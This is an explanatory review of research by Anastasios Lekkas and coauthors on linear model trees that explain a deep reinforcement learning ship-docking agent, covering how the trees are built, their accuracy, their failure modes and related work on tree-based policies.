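# Anastasios Lekkas and coauthors on model trees for explaining deep reinforcement learning robots in real time

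## What is being explained, and why use a tree to explain it?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence develop ways for people to understand how machine-learning systems arrive at their outputs. In robotics, the system is often a neural network that controls the robot. One way to explain such a network is to fit a simpler model to its behaviour and inspect that model instead.

In 2023 the journal *Neurocomputing* published *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents in real-time robotic applications*, in which Vilde Gjærum, Inga Strümke, Jakob Løver, Timothy Miller and Anastasios Lekkas surveyed and analysed the available ways of building model trees to explain robots that have learned their behaviour by trial and error. A model tree is a decision tree with a small predictive model at each end point. The abstract reports that a tree needs to predict several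 outputs at once to capture how a robot's actions depend on one another, and that trees are more accurate and quicker to build when the builder uses knowledge of the task to rank the input features.

This account of the 2023 article is based on its abstract, which contains no numbers. The measurements and step-by-step detail come from companion papers by overlapping groups of authors and describe the trees in those papers, which may differ from the trees in the article.

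### Lekkas and the series of papers

Lekkas is an associate professor of autonomous systems at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and works mainly on surface and underwater vehicles. In the NTNU staff profile *Anastasios Lekkas*, Lekkas writes that a main goal is to "merge Artificial Intelligence (AI) methods with control engineering" to develop machines with more autonomy. The case for tree explanations comes from papers Lekkas wrote with others, so the credit is shared.

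Lekkas also managed EXAIGON, a project on explainable AI planned for 2020 to 2024 with a budget of 20 million Norwegian kroner, 16 million of it from the Research Council of Norway. NTNU's *EXAIGON* page lists the obstacles to deploying AI as a lack of transparency, a lack of robustness and an inability to generalise beyond past experience. Explanation bears directly on transparency, but it can at best help people find problems with robustness and generalisation. Lekkas has directed SFI AutoShip, a research centre for autonomous ships, since August 2022, and the centre's *News & Events* page still shows Lekkas as director at a workshop in March 2026.

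The series starts from a master's thesis for which Ella-Lovise Rørvik, then a student at NTNU, trained a neural network in 2020 to dock a simulated ship. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) fitted the first tree to that network in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, a paper from the 2021 European Control Conference whose preprint followed a year later. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021) then compared the tree with two better-known explanation methods on the same ship in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, a journal paper also from 2021 with a later preprint, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved how the tree is built and designed separate displays for developers and for seafarers.

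The other two papers are the *Neurocomputing* article and a December 2022 preprint, *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*. In the preprint, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) used trees to answer "what if?" questions about how the network would have acted in a different state, for the ship and for a simulated pendulum. These five papers make up the doctorate that Gjærum (2023) completed at NTNU, supervised by Lekkas and Strümke.

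According to the journal paper's contribution statement, Gjærum and Lekkas conceived the idea, while Gjærum wrote the software, ran the simulations and wrote the manuscript with support from Strümke and Lekkas. Lekkas has since continued to work on explaining robots' behavior, using different tools. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) use a genetic algorithm to generate "what if" explanations for a small mobile robot, and they demonstrate the method both in simulation and on a real robot.

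### The docking agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a state (a list of numbers describing its situation), takes an action, and gets a reward from a function the programmer designed. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to collect more reward per attempt. In a robot, the policy acts as the controller, and in deep reinforcement learning (DRL) it is a deep neural network. DRL suits docking because traditional control methods usually need an accurate mathematical model of the ship and its surroundings, which is hard to get.

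Docking takes a vessel from open water to a fixed place along a quay. It has three phases: approach, berthing, in which the vessel manoeuvres through confined water to the berthing point, and mooring, in which the crew fastens it. Rørvik's agent handles the approach and berthing from up to 400 metres away in a simulation based on Trondheim harbour. The agent's state consists of nine features.

| Feature | Meaning |
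|---|---|
| x̃, ỹ | Distance to the berthing point along the ship's own lengthwise and sideways axes |
| ψ̃ | Difference between the ship's heading and the heading it should have at the berth |
| u, v | Forward and sideways speed |
| r | Rate of turn |
| l | Whether the ship has touched an obstacle (yes or no) |
| d_obs, ψ̃_obs | Distance and direction to the nearest point of the nearest obstacle |

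The contact signal l matters only during training, when it triggers a large penalty and ends the attempt. Gjærum and colleagues therefore dropped it in the journal paper, and the later trees use the remaining eight features.

The policy outputs five numbers that control three thrusters. Two are azimuth thrusters at the stern, which can rotate. Each takes a force between −70 and 100 kilonewtons and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The third is a tunnel thruster at the bow, which pushes sideways with up to 50 kilonewtons in either direction. Many settings of these five controls produce the same total force and turning moment on the hull, and an azimuth thruster's angle has no effect while its force is zero. Anyone who studies one control on its own can therefore easily misread what the ship is doing, which helps explain why the 2023 article emphasizes predicting several outputs together.

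The reward needed a lot of engineering. The agent earned points for being near the berthing point and, once close, for having the right heading. It lost points for coming near obstacles. Contact with the harbour carried a penalty of 600, while the term for nearness to the berthing point gave at most 2.5 per step. With only these terms, the agent stayed away from the berth, because the quay beside it also counts as an obstacle. Adding a reward for moving closer to the berth fixed this. Rørvik also trained the agent in stages, beginning with holding the ship at a point and berthing from close by, and used the results as the starting point for training on the full task.

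The network is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 400 units each. Its nine inputs and five outputs bring the total to roughly 166,000 weights and biases. Researchers call it a black box because nobody can work out its docking strategy by reading these numbers, even though all of them are visible. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), discourages large changes to the policy so that a single batch of experience cannot disrupt learning. Training settled after about 6 million interactions, or at least 2,400 attempts, since each attempt lasts at most 2,500 steps.

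The simulated harbour is easier than a real one in several ways. The simulator treats the ship as a rigid body that can move forward, move sideways and rotate, with no external forces acting on it. Gjærum and colleagues point out in the journal paper that outside disturbances affect a vessel most at low speed, and vessels dock at low speed. The agent also ignores the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) and, according to the conference paper by Gjærum and colleagues, speed rules inside the harbour. The simulation is stricter than reality in one respect, because it counts any touch as a crash, whereas a real ship may bump the quay gently. I would not read much into this strictness, though it matters when counting failures.

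A tree that copies this policy well has copied behaviour from calm, empty water. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a tree could also copy a policy trained in wind and traffic.

### A tree with a line in each leaf

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to copy a black box's outputs, so that people can inspect the copy. In the doctoral thesis, Gjærum describes collecting states, recording the network's action for each, and training the simpler model on these pairs as though the network's actions were the right answers. This method needs no access to the network's internal workings, so it works for any kind of controller. However, an explanation taken from the copy holds for the original only as far as the two agree, and this agreement is called fidelity. In the docking work, the surrogate runs alongside the network, which keeps control of the ship.

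The surrogate here is a linear model tree (LMT). Like any decision tree, it divides the input space into regions. Each branch compares one feature with a threshold (is the nearest obstacle more than 30 metres away, say) and the answer decides which branch comes next, until the state lands in a leaf, an end point that stands for one region. In the most basic regression tree, every state in a region gets the same constant prediction. An LMT has a linear formula in each leaf instead:

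prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + c

The x's are the eight state features, and the weights w and the constant c come from ordinary least-squares regression on the data in that leaf. The docking trees have five such formulas per leaf, one for each control. The whole tree is a piecewise linear function that can jump at the borders between regions.

A small example shows the advantage of linear leaves. Let x be −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y be 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, forming a V. The best single line is y = 1.2, which leaves a total squared error of 2.8. A tree that splits at zero and uses y = −x on the left and y = x on the right has no error. An ordinary tree, with a constant in each leaf, can only reduce the error to 2.0 with one split, and it needs five leaves, one per point, to eliminate it.

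The single line would also be a bad explanation, because its slope of zero suggests that x has no influence on y. The two leaves show that y falls by one for each unit increase in x to the left of the split (a weight of −1) and rises by one to the right (a weight of +1). The authors use leaf weights in this way to produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for an output.

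### Why not LIME or SHAP?

General-purpose explanation methods already existed. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction by generating many altered versions of the input and recording the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and this model serves as the explanation. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds to the possible line-ups. The players are the input features, and their shares plus a baseline value add up to the prediction.

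SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, so a moving robot has to keep repeating the computation. SHAP is computationally demanding, and LIME has to fit a new model for every prediction. A linear model tree (LMT) is slow to build, but it is finished before the ship sets off. It also covers the policy's whole range, so in principle someone could use it to study the full strategy, although large trees make this hard in practice.

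In the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues also object that the altered inputs may be unrealistic, in which case the explanation depends on how the network behaves in situations that never occur. SHAP in particular assumes that input features are independent of one another, which is often false for robots. For example, when the harbour and berth are fixed, the ship's position and heading determine where the nearest obstacle is. A method that changes the obstacle distance but not the position therefore describes an impossible situation.

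This complaint seems fair, but it partly applies to trees too. For the first tree, the authors began by sampling the feature space at random, which can also produce impossible states. For the journal paper, they used data from the agent's own runs. Dependent features can also make the attributions within a leaf ambiguous. When two inputs rise and fall together, least squares can divide the weight between them in several ways that predict almost equally well but give different attributions.

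## How are the trees built, and which choices matter?

A linear model tree (LMT) learns from recorded pairs of states and network actions. For the journal paper, Gjærum and colleagues collected these pairs by recording the docking agent's run from each of 1,000 starting points in the simulated harbour. They built trees on 800 of these runs, used 50 for validation and kept 150 for the final test.

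They turned these recordings into a tree by adapting Anson Wong's *model tree* (2020), an open-source program based on a standard 1984 method called CART (classification and regression trees). Wong's program fits a model of the user's choice in each leaf and stops growing the tree at a maximum depth. The NTNU group replaced the depth limit and added some randomness. Later they restricted which features the program could split on.

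### Growing the tree

All the states start in a single leaf. The program then works as follows:

1. For each feature, it places evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest values in the leaf.
2. At each threshold, it divides the states into two groups, one at or below the threshold and one above it.
3. It fits least-squares formulas to each group and computes their mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the formulas' outputs and the network's.
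4. It adds the two groups' errors and stores the feature and threshold with the lowest sum as the leaf's best split.
5. It chooses a leaf, carries out that leaf's best split, and repeats steps 1 to 4 for the two new leaves.
6. It returns to step 5 until the tree has the maximum number of leaves or no leaf has an acceptable split.

A split is acceptable if it reduces the error and leaves at least a set number of states in each group. Without this minimum, the program could lower the error by splitting off tiny groups, because a formula with eight weights and a constant can usually fit any nine states exactly. The formulas for those groups would be useless for new states.

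The evenly spaced grid saves time, because trying a threshold between every two neighbouring values takes too long on a large data set. But a single extreme value can make the grid too coarse. With 20 steps between 0 and 100 metres, the program tries an obstacle distance every 5 metres. If one stray state is at 400 metres, the same 20 steps are 20 metres apart.

The published formulas score a split by adding the two groups' mean errors, ignoring group size, which can favor a worse split. Suppose one split of 1,000 states separates 10 states with no error from 990 with a mean error of 1, while another makes two groups of 500 with a mean error of 0.6 each. The plain sum gives the first split the better score (1 against 1.2), although its average error over all the states is much higher (0.99 against 0.6). Wong describes a weighted loss, which would avoid this problem, so the program may well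 score splits better than the formulas suggest.

Step 5 is also unclear. In the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues write that the program next splits the leaf where a split would reduce the error most. But under their formula, it splits the leaf whose two new groups would have the largest combined error. If a split would reduce leaf A's error from 11 to 10 and leaf B's from 8 to 2, the program would choose B under the written rule but A under the formula. The journal paper repeats the formula, so anyone who reimplements the method should probably try both rules.

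### Limiting leaves instead of depth

The depth of a leaf is the number of splits above it. A depth limit is the same for every branch, but Gjærum and colleagues expected the docking policy to involve more intricate manoeuvres near the berth than in open water. If every branch has the same depth, a tree that suits open water may be too crude near the berth. A tree deep enough for the berth may overfit in open water, picking up quirks of the data instead of the policy's general behaviour.

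Limiting the total number of leaves lets the program grow some branches deeper than others. The first docking tree had 681 leaves at depths from 5 to 15. A tree with every leaf at depth 15 would have 32,768.

The leaf limit also makes the choice in step 5 important, because the order in which the program splits leaves determines which ones it splits before reaching the limit. Without a limit, the order wouldn't affect the final tree, apart from random variation, since a leaf's best split depends only on the states inside it.

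Each split uses a single feature, so the program has to approximate a diagonal border with a staircase of splits, which uses up leaves. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) allows slanted splits, which compare a weighted combination of features with a threshold. On nine control tasks, its models copied the policies more accurately and with fewer parameters than the existing methods tested. Gjærum and colleagues had considered slanted splits but rejected them because they are harder to read and make trees much slower to build.

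### What greedy search can miss

The program uses a greedy search, which takes the best split available at the moment and never reconsiders it. Most tree-building programs are greedy because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, meaning no known method reliably solves large cases quickly. A greedy search can miss an excellent split that becomes available only after one that looks useless.

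A greedy program can miss an accurate tree because it rejects a first split that brings no improvement on its own. For example, suppose three inputs can each be −1 or 1, and the output is their product. The best single linear formula predicts zero for all eight combinations, for a total squared error of 8. Splitting on any one input leaves the error at 8, so the program stops. Splitting both halves again on a second input would have reduced the error to zero, because the output in each of the four leaves would equal either the third input or its negative.

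Gjærum and colleagues try to reduce this problem by randomly shifting each threshold by up to 2% of a grid step and varying each leaf's score in step 5 by up to 2%. A greedy program cannot guarantee the best tree anyway, so they see no need for it to build the same tree every time. Several runs in parallel can explore more possibilities in the same time.

These changes are small. On a grid with 20-metre steps, a threshold moves by at most 0.4 metres. Varying the scores only changes the order of leaves that were nearly tied. Neither change lets the program accept a split that brings no improvement, so it would still fail on the example with three inputs.

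Wang, McTavish and colleagues (2026) tackle the problem more directly in *CLARITree*. For each possible split, their program completes the rest of the tree with a greedy search, then compares the finished trees. This would solve the three-input example. They prove that, after penalties for complexity, looking ahead never fits the training data worse than their greedy method, and that for some data the greedy tree's error is arbitrarily many times larger.

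On real data the difference was usually modest. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 16 data sets covering subjects such as house prices and bike rentals. The two methods tied on seven, and on the rest the greedy trees explained at most 4 percentage points less of the variation in new data. A search for fully optimal trees exceeded its ten-minute limit on all five large data sets. The docking trees may therefore lose little accuracy through greedy search, but none of the 16 data sets comes from a robot, and a control policy can switch abruptly between manoeuvres.

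### Getting the right data

The first version of the program was very sensitive to its training data. In the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues describe a balanced data set as the most important and most challenging part of the work. The tree needs only a few examples where the policy is nearly linear but many where it bends sharply, and those areas are hard to identify in advance.

They therefore collected data in rounds. They built a tree from randomly sampled states, let it steer the simulated ship, and gathered more states from its failed attempts. Then they built a new tree on the improved data set. After ten rounds they compared the trees on separate validation data and kept the one from the ninth. The process was slow, partly because the data set grew and each new tree took longer to build.

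Letting the tree steer reveals a weakness that doesn't show in the network's own runs. A tree that steers slightly wrong drifts into states the network would have avoided, so recordings of the network contain few examples of them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also collect data repeatedly, for a similar reason. They group similar states into clusters and sample new states around the cluster centres, so that places the agent visits often, such as the area near its starting state, do not dominate the data.

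Drift matters less for a tree that only explains, because it mostly needs to be accurate in the states that the network reaches.

### Ordering the features

In the journal paper, Gjærum and colleagues found they did not need the ten rounds if they changed how the program looks for splits. Their method, ordered feature splitting, puts the eight features into three groups, in an order meant to match the logic of a ship's guidance system. Position and heading relative to the berth come first (x̃, ỹ and ψ̃), then the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, then the three velocities. The program looks for an acceptable split in one group and moves on to the next only if it finds none.

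The order applies only to the splits. The formulas in the leaves still use all eight features, so the ship's speed can affect a prediction even if no split leading to the leaf uses speed.

Ordering made building faster:

| Features the program may split on | 10 leaves | 50 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature at any time | 74.75 s | 171.45 s |
| Ordered groups | 52.75 s | 117.91 s |

The faster search cuts build time by 29% for the smaller tree and 31% for the larger one. When the first group contains an acceptable split, the program searches three features instead of eight, which would cut the number of thresholds by more than 60%. The smaller reduction in time suggests that the program often had to search later groups too, or that it spent much of its time on other work. The paper gives one time for each setting, although the builds are partly random. Avoiding ten rounds of building on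 a growing data set probably saves far more time than the faster search.

The ordered trees were also more accurate, even though a program that can split on any feature has every option the restricted program has. When free to choose any feature, a greedy program takes the best immediate split, which can lead to a worse tree. Splitting by position first may leave simpler regions for later splits. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still miss good splits that only become available after a bad one.

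The results of the 2023 *Neurocomputing* article also indicate that a hierarchy of features based on domain knowledge brings both benefits, but how much the domain knowledge itself contributes is less clear. Gjærum and colleagues chose the order by hand. They write that many orders might work, recommend testing several, and leave a more systematic method to future work. They compare their order only with no order. Testing the groups in reversed or shuffled order would help show whether knowledge of docking matters or whether any restriction on the search would be enough. The ordered trees were also trained on the agent's own runs instead of random states, so better data may partly explain why the ten rounds were unnecessary.

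The order also affects where regions end up in the tree, which matters for the later work on "what if?" questions. In the counterfactuals preprint, Gjærum and colleagues reuse an ordered tree from the journal paper and assume that similar regions sit near each other in it. Ordering should help with this, but two states a metre apart can still fall on opposite sides of the first threshold and end up in opposite halves of the tree.

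### One tree or five?

To copy the five controls, a designer can use either a separate tree for each or a single tree with five formulas in every leaf and splits chosen by their average error across the controls. Gjærum and colleagues used a single tree in both docking papers because it is simpler and much faster to build than five trees.

Averaging only works if the controls share a common scale. An error of 10% of the full range is 18 degrees for a stern thruster's angle and 10 kilonewtons for the bow thruster's force. These errors become 324 and 100 when squared, so the angle would count more than three times as much as the force. Lekkas and coauthors therefore normalise the outputs first.

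The 2023 article reports that multiple outputs help a tree capture coupled actions, which is a stronger reason to use them than convenience. A stern thruster's force and angle are coupled because the angle has no effect at zero force and different pairs of settings can produce the same push. For example, a force of 50 kilonewtons at 90 degrees pushes the ship exactly as −50 kilonewtons at −90 degrees does.

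Suppose a policy switches from the first pair to the second when the ship comes within 20 metres of the quay, which leaves the push on the ship unchanged. Separate trees copy the two controls, and the force tree switches at 20 metres but the angle tree switches at 22. Between 22 and 20 metres, the copy combines 50 kilonewtons with −90 degrees and pushes the ship the wrong way at full strength, even though the force tree is correct and the angle tree switches only two metres early. A single tree avoids this mismatch because both formulas change at the same threshold.

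*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) includes the general argument, not limited to model trees, that a tree with several outputs can use splits that exploit correlations between the outputs, which separate models cannot do. A shared tree will not always be more accurate, though, because each separate tree can place its splits where they are useful for its own control.

A shared tree captures the coupling between the controls only by giving them the same region borders. Within a leaf, least squares fits each control separately, so the five formulas are the same as if five separate trees each had that region. The average error also counts a wrong angle in full when the thruster's force is zero, so the program may use splits on differences that don't affect the ship. Scoring splits by the total force and turning moment on the hull could fix this, and Gjærum and colleagues already calculate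 both when they evaluate finished trees.

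## How much accuracy is lost, and can people read the tree?

The most accurate docking tree's outputs differ from the network's by an average of 1 to 2% of each control's range. The tree has 312 leaves, which is too many for anyone to grasp as a whole, but a person can trace how it produces any single output.

### Three kinds of transparency

In both docking papers, Gjærum and colleagues use three categories of transparency:

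- A simulatable model is simple enough for a person to grasp as a whole.
- A decomposable model consists of parts that a person can understand one at a time.
- An algorithmically transparent model is open to mathematical analysis.

By these definitions, an LMT that splits on one feature at a time is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Whether it is simulatable depends on its size.

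The 312-leaf tree contains 311 splits and 1,560 formulas, with about 14,000 weights and constants in total. But to work out one set of controls, a person follows at most 12 splits and calculates five formulas with eight weights each, which is tedious but feasible with a calculator. The same calculation for the network takes about 166,000 multiplications.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish how hard it is to reproduce one action from how hard it is to read the whole policy. They estimated both without human subjects by writing policies out as simple code and measuring the code's running time and size. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network's code could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters.

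Kohler and colleagues also cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations. An LMT is a decision tree with equations in its leaves, and each docking leaf has 40 weights, so these studies do not show that people would find it easy to read.

Algorithmic transparency is a weak requirement, because software can also prove properties of small neural networks. Decomposability is more useful, because a developer who wants to know how the agent behaves 20 metres from the quay can inspect the relevant part of the tree. Gjærum and colleagues argue that ordering the features makes that part easier to find. However, a docking ship passes through many leaves, and understanding each one separately doesn't explain the manoeuvre.

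### How closely the trees copy the network

For the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues measured the first tree's errors over 1,000 episodes with random starting points. They stopped each episode at step 800, when the ship had usually reached the berth. After that the ship repeats a cycle of states in which the tree's errors are small, so longer episodes would have made the average error look smaller.

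For the journal paper, they compared three new trees with the network on the network's own runs from the 150 test starting points. The errors below are mean absolute errors as a share of each control's full range, from the control copied best to the one copied worst.

| Tree | Leaves | Depth of leaves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree (conference paper) | 681 | 5–15 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Greedy tree (journal paper) | 467 | 3–16 | 3.8–7.8% |
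| Smaller ordered tree (journal paper) | 100 | 3–11 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Larger ordered tree (journal paper) | 312 | 3–12 | 1.3–2.1% |

The 312-leaf tree has an average error of about 3.5 kilonewtons in each stern thruster's force, 2.5 to 3.7 degrees in its angle, and 1.3 kilonewtons in the bow thruster's force.

Ordering made the trees smaller and more accurate. The 100-leaf ordered tree has about a fifth as many leaves as the greedy tree from the same paper, and less than half its error on every control. Of the two ordered trees, the larger has three times as many leaves and an average error just over a fifth lower.

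Gjærum and colleagues also compare the 312-leaf tree with the first tree and report gains of 5 to 8 percentage points per control. This comparison overstates the effect of ordering, because the 467-leaf greedy tree also beats the first tree. Some of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as the new training data or the different test. The comparison within the journal paper is fairer, although it compares the two best ordered trees with only one greedy tree.

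The first tree made its largest errors early in the episodes, far from the harbour, where its outputs were noisy but roughly followed the network's. This is somewhat reassuring because a ship has more room to recover in open water.

Gjærum and colleagues judged all their trees too large to be simulatable and concluded that they should be chosen on accuracy alone. That makes sense if the tree only produces live explanations and nobody reads it. I think the 100-leaf tree could be better for a developer who wants to inspect the policy part by part, because it has a third as many leaves to check and its average error is only about half a percentage point higher.

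### Why a small average error can end in a collision

When the first tree steered the ship itself, it failed (touched an obstacle) about 3% more often than the network. In episodes where only the tree failed, the two usually steered similarly, so Gjærum and colleagues consider the tree's explanations useful even there. The tree and the network differed most in episodes where the network failed. The tree may have had too little data or too few leaves for those situations, or the network may never have found a good strategy for them.

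The journal paper gives no failure rate for the three later trees. Instead, Gjærum and colleagues show individual runs, including two difficult ones that the network completes. In one, the ship has to reverse and then straighten up while controlling its forward and sideways speed. According to the text, both ordered trees complete this run and only the greedy tree hits the harbour, but the captions label all three trees' runs as failures. In the other, the route passes close to the harbour's edge. The captions again label all three runs as failures, and Gjærum and colleagues add only that the 312-leaf tree did best.

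A vessel steered by a tree with an average error of 2% can hit the quay for several reasons. One is that the tree may occasionally make a large error. For the 312-leaf tree, the standard deviation of the error is 2.1 to 2.8 times the mean absolute error, depending on the control. The ratio would be about 1.25 if the errors followed a bell curve around zero, so most of the errors must be small and a few much larger. A single large error beside the quay may be enough to cause a collision.

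Small errors in separate controls can also add up. Suppose the network turns the ship on the spot by running one stern thruster forwards at 50 kilonewtons and the other backwards at 50, but the tree predicts 53.5 forwards and 46.5 backwards. Each error is only about 2% of the thruster's range, but together they produce a net forward force of 7 kilonewtons instead of zero.

When the tree steers, its errors can also build up as it drifts away from the network's route. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this can be severe even in stable systems. In the worst cases, a smooth copy of an expert makes larger errors when in control than on the expert's runs, by a factor that grows exponentially with the run's length. If a deviation grew by just 1% per step, it would be about 2,900 times as large after 800 steps. The proof doesn't directly cover trees,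 because their outputs jump between leaves, and a good docking policy corrects many deviations. Still, a tree with a low error on the network's runs may not dock safely.

Conversely, a tree can complete the task even where its outputs would count as inaccurate. From one starting point, the 312-leaf tree took a different route from the network and still docked, though it earned less reward.

Experiments on simpler tasks show that trees with similar accuracy can perform very differently. In the bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Cichocki trained small trees to balance a pole on a cart. Two of them had almost the same structure and similarly low errors on the training data, but one scored a perfect 10,000 and the other 597. Cichocki's explanation is that the successful tree rarely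 let the pole come close to falling, so running it produced few examples of those critical states for training later trees. An expert inspecting both trees could easily approve the wrong one, so even a tree small enough to read needs testing.

Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found a similar gap in trees with linear formulas in their leaves. The trees copied a network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring. They used two networks that both scored a perfect 500 at balancing a pole, but one tolerated noise better than the other. A tree that copied the more sensitive network had a median error of 1.13 and scored 15, worse than random play. A tree that copied the more robust network had a slightly larger error, 1.34, but scored 75.

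Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees steered into situations the sensitive network had not learned to handle. The problem is worse for their trees than it would be for docking, because their trees choose between a few fixed actions, so a small error can reverse a decision. Still, the result suggests that training the docking network in wind and waves might produce a policy that a tree can copy more safely.

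### Could a tree replace the network?

A tree that docked well enough could replace the network. Its explanations would then describe the actual controller, so fidelity to the network would no longer matter. Gjærum and colleagues raise this possibility in the journal paper but acknowledge that the network still docks better.

Carbone, a master's student supervised by Lekkas, had already tried replacing the network with a tree on another task in *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020). Carbone fitted trees with linear or quadratic formulas in the leaves to a DRL agent that follows a path. According to the abstract, the linear trees performed slightly worse than the network. Deeper trees copied the network better but were less transparent. Carbone concludes that a tree may replace the network if an expert is satisfied with the tree's behaviour and transparency.

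That condition is harder to meet for docking. An agent following a path can usually steer back after a small error, but a docking ship may hit the quay before it can correct its course.

A replacement tree that steers during docking would probably also need different training data, collected in something like the conference paper's rounds. Kohler and colleagues found that copies generally performed better when they trained partly on states they had reached themselves, with the expert supplying the right action for each.

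Another problem is that a tree's output can jump when it switches from one leaf to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree with a limited set of forces replaces a network that balances a pole. The tree cannot hold the pole perfectly upright as the network does, so it keeps switching the direction of its push. The docking trees' linear formulas allow smoother control within a leaf, but their outputs still sometimes change abruptly when the ship's state moves into a new leaf.

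### How small can a tree controller be?

Recent results on other simulated robots depend heavily on the task. With only 12 leaves, Cichocki's trees matched the network on both pole balancing and Swimmer, a worm-like robot with eight inputs and two controls. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 inputs and three controls, trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored under 1,000, while the network scored 3,766. Trees with 1,000 leaves still scored only about 3,000.

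Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, saw a similar pattern with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their trees matched the network on Swimmer but fell far short of it on two walking and running robots. Like Cichocki's, these trees have a fixed action in each leaf, which puts them at a disadvantage compared with trees that have linear leaves.

In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) obtained better results by training trees with linear leaves directly through reinforcement learning, without copying a network. They tested the trees on a spacecraft landing task (LunarLander) and a two-legged robot (BipedalWalker). Their own trees use slanted splits, which combine several inputs, but they also tested an existing method whose splits each use one input, like those in the docking trees.

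| Task | Kind of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Copied, fixed actions | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | Copied, fixed actions | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (walking) | Copied, fixed actions | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| LunarLander | Trained directly, linear leaves, single-feature splits | 256 | 276 |
| LunarLander | Trained directly, linear leaves, slanted splits | 282 | 276 |
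| BipedalWalker | Trained directly, linear leaves, single-feature splits | 301 | 315 |
| BipedalWalker | Trained directly, linear leaves, slanted splits | 325 | 315 |

The LunarLander trees have at most 16 leaves and the BipedalWalker trees at most 128. The slanted trees beat the networks, but they are hard to read because each split can involve all 24 inputs on BipedalWalker. Trees with single-feature splits scored 7% and 4% below the networks. Panda and colleagues gave the networks about as many parameters as the trees, so a larger network might have done better.

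Their results also support the use of linear leaves. When they replaced the fixed actions in another slanted-tree method with linear formulas, its score rose from 132 to 268 on LunarLander and from 78 to 245 on BipedalWalker.

A designer can also start with a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic removed rarely used branches and checked the score after each cut. On LunarLander, the score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Scores varied widely between episodes, so this pattern may be partly noise, but the 32-leaf tree kept most of the performance with 3% of the original leaves. They did not test whether people found the smaller trees easier to understand, and they point out that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

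Letting some branches grow deeper than others can also keep a tree small. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), uneven trees came closer to the original controller's performance than full trees with the same number of splits, provided they had enough splits. This supports the decision to limit the number of leaves in the docking trees instead of their depth.

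Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state features was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy could be. The docking trees use eight features, the same number as Swimmer and LunarLander, where small trees do well. But docking has five controls instead of two, and a single touch counts as a failure. Training a small tree with linear leaves directly on the docking task would be a good way to test whether the task itself requires hundreds of leaves or only copying this network does.

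## Are the explanations fast enough for live use, and are they right?

A docking tree can compute feature attributions almost instantly, and the "what if?" explanations take a fraction of a second on average. It is harder to say whether they are right. The attributions describe the tree, which may differ from the network. The "what if?" explanations describe the network correctly but may involve situations that could never happen.

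### Who needs an explanation during docking?

In the journal paper, Gjærum and colleagues argue for live explanations by contrasting developers with operators. A developer works in a simulator, deliberately looks for odd behaviour and can study one manoeuvre for as long as needed. An operator supervises a real ship and may have only moments to decide whether to take over, with people and equipment at risk. The operator also has other instruments and a view of the quay, so too much detail in an explanation could do harm.

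It is less clear that an attribution would help with this decision. It shows which inputs contributed to a thruster command, but the operator needs to know whether the command is safe, and the attribution could look sensible even when the ship is about to hit the quay.

In the conference paper, Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement between the first tree and the network could trigger an alarm, because the two disagreed most in episodes where the network failed. The operator would not have to interpret anything, but the researchers did not test the idea. False alarms could be a problem, because the first tree also made large errors in open water.

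### Two displays

Gjærum and colleagues give the developer plots of every attribution at every step, along with the ship's state and the five controls. Shading marks where the tree's output differs from the network's, so the developer can see when an attribution may be unreliable. The researchers say these plots take too long to read for live use.

The operator's display shows the ship in the harbour, with the thruster settings and the total force and turning moment drawn on the hull. Next to it are importance scores for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The program calculates these scores by ignoring the signs of the attributions, adding them up across the five controls and then combining related inputs. For example, the velocity score covers forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A high velocity score means that velocity mattered a lot to the network's decision,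 but it is easy to mistake for a high speed.

This reduces 40 attributions to four numbers but drops their signs, so the operator can't tell whether the ship's speed pushed a thruster towards more force or less. Each control also counts equally, so a stern thruster's angle supplies a fifth of the total even when the thruster produces no force and its angle is irrelevant.

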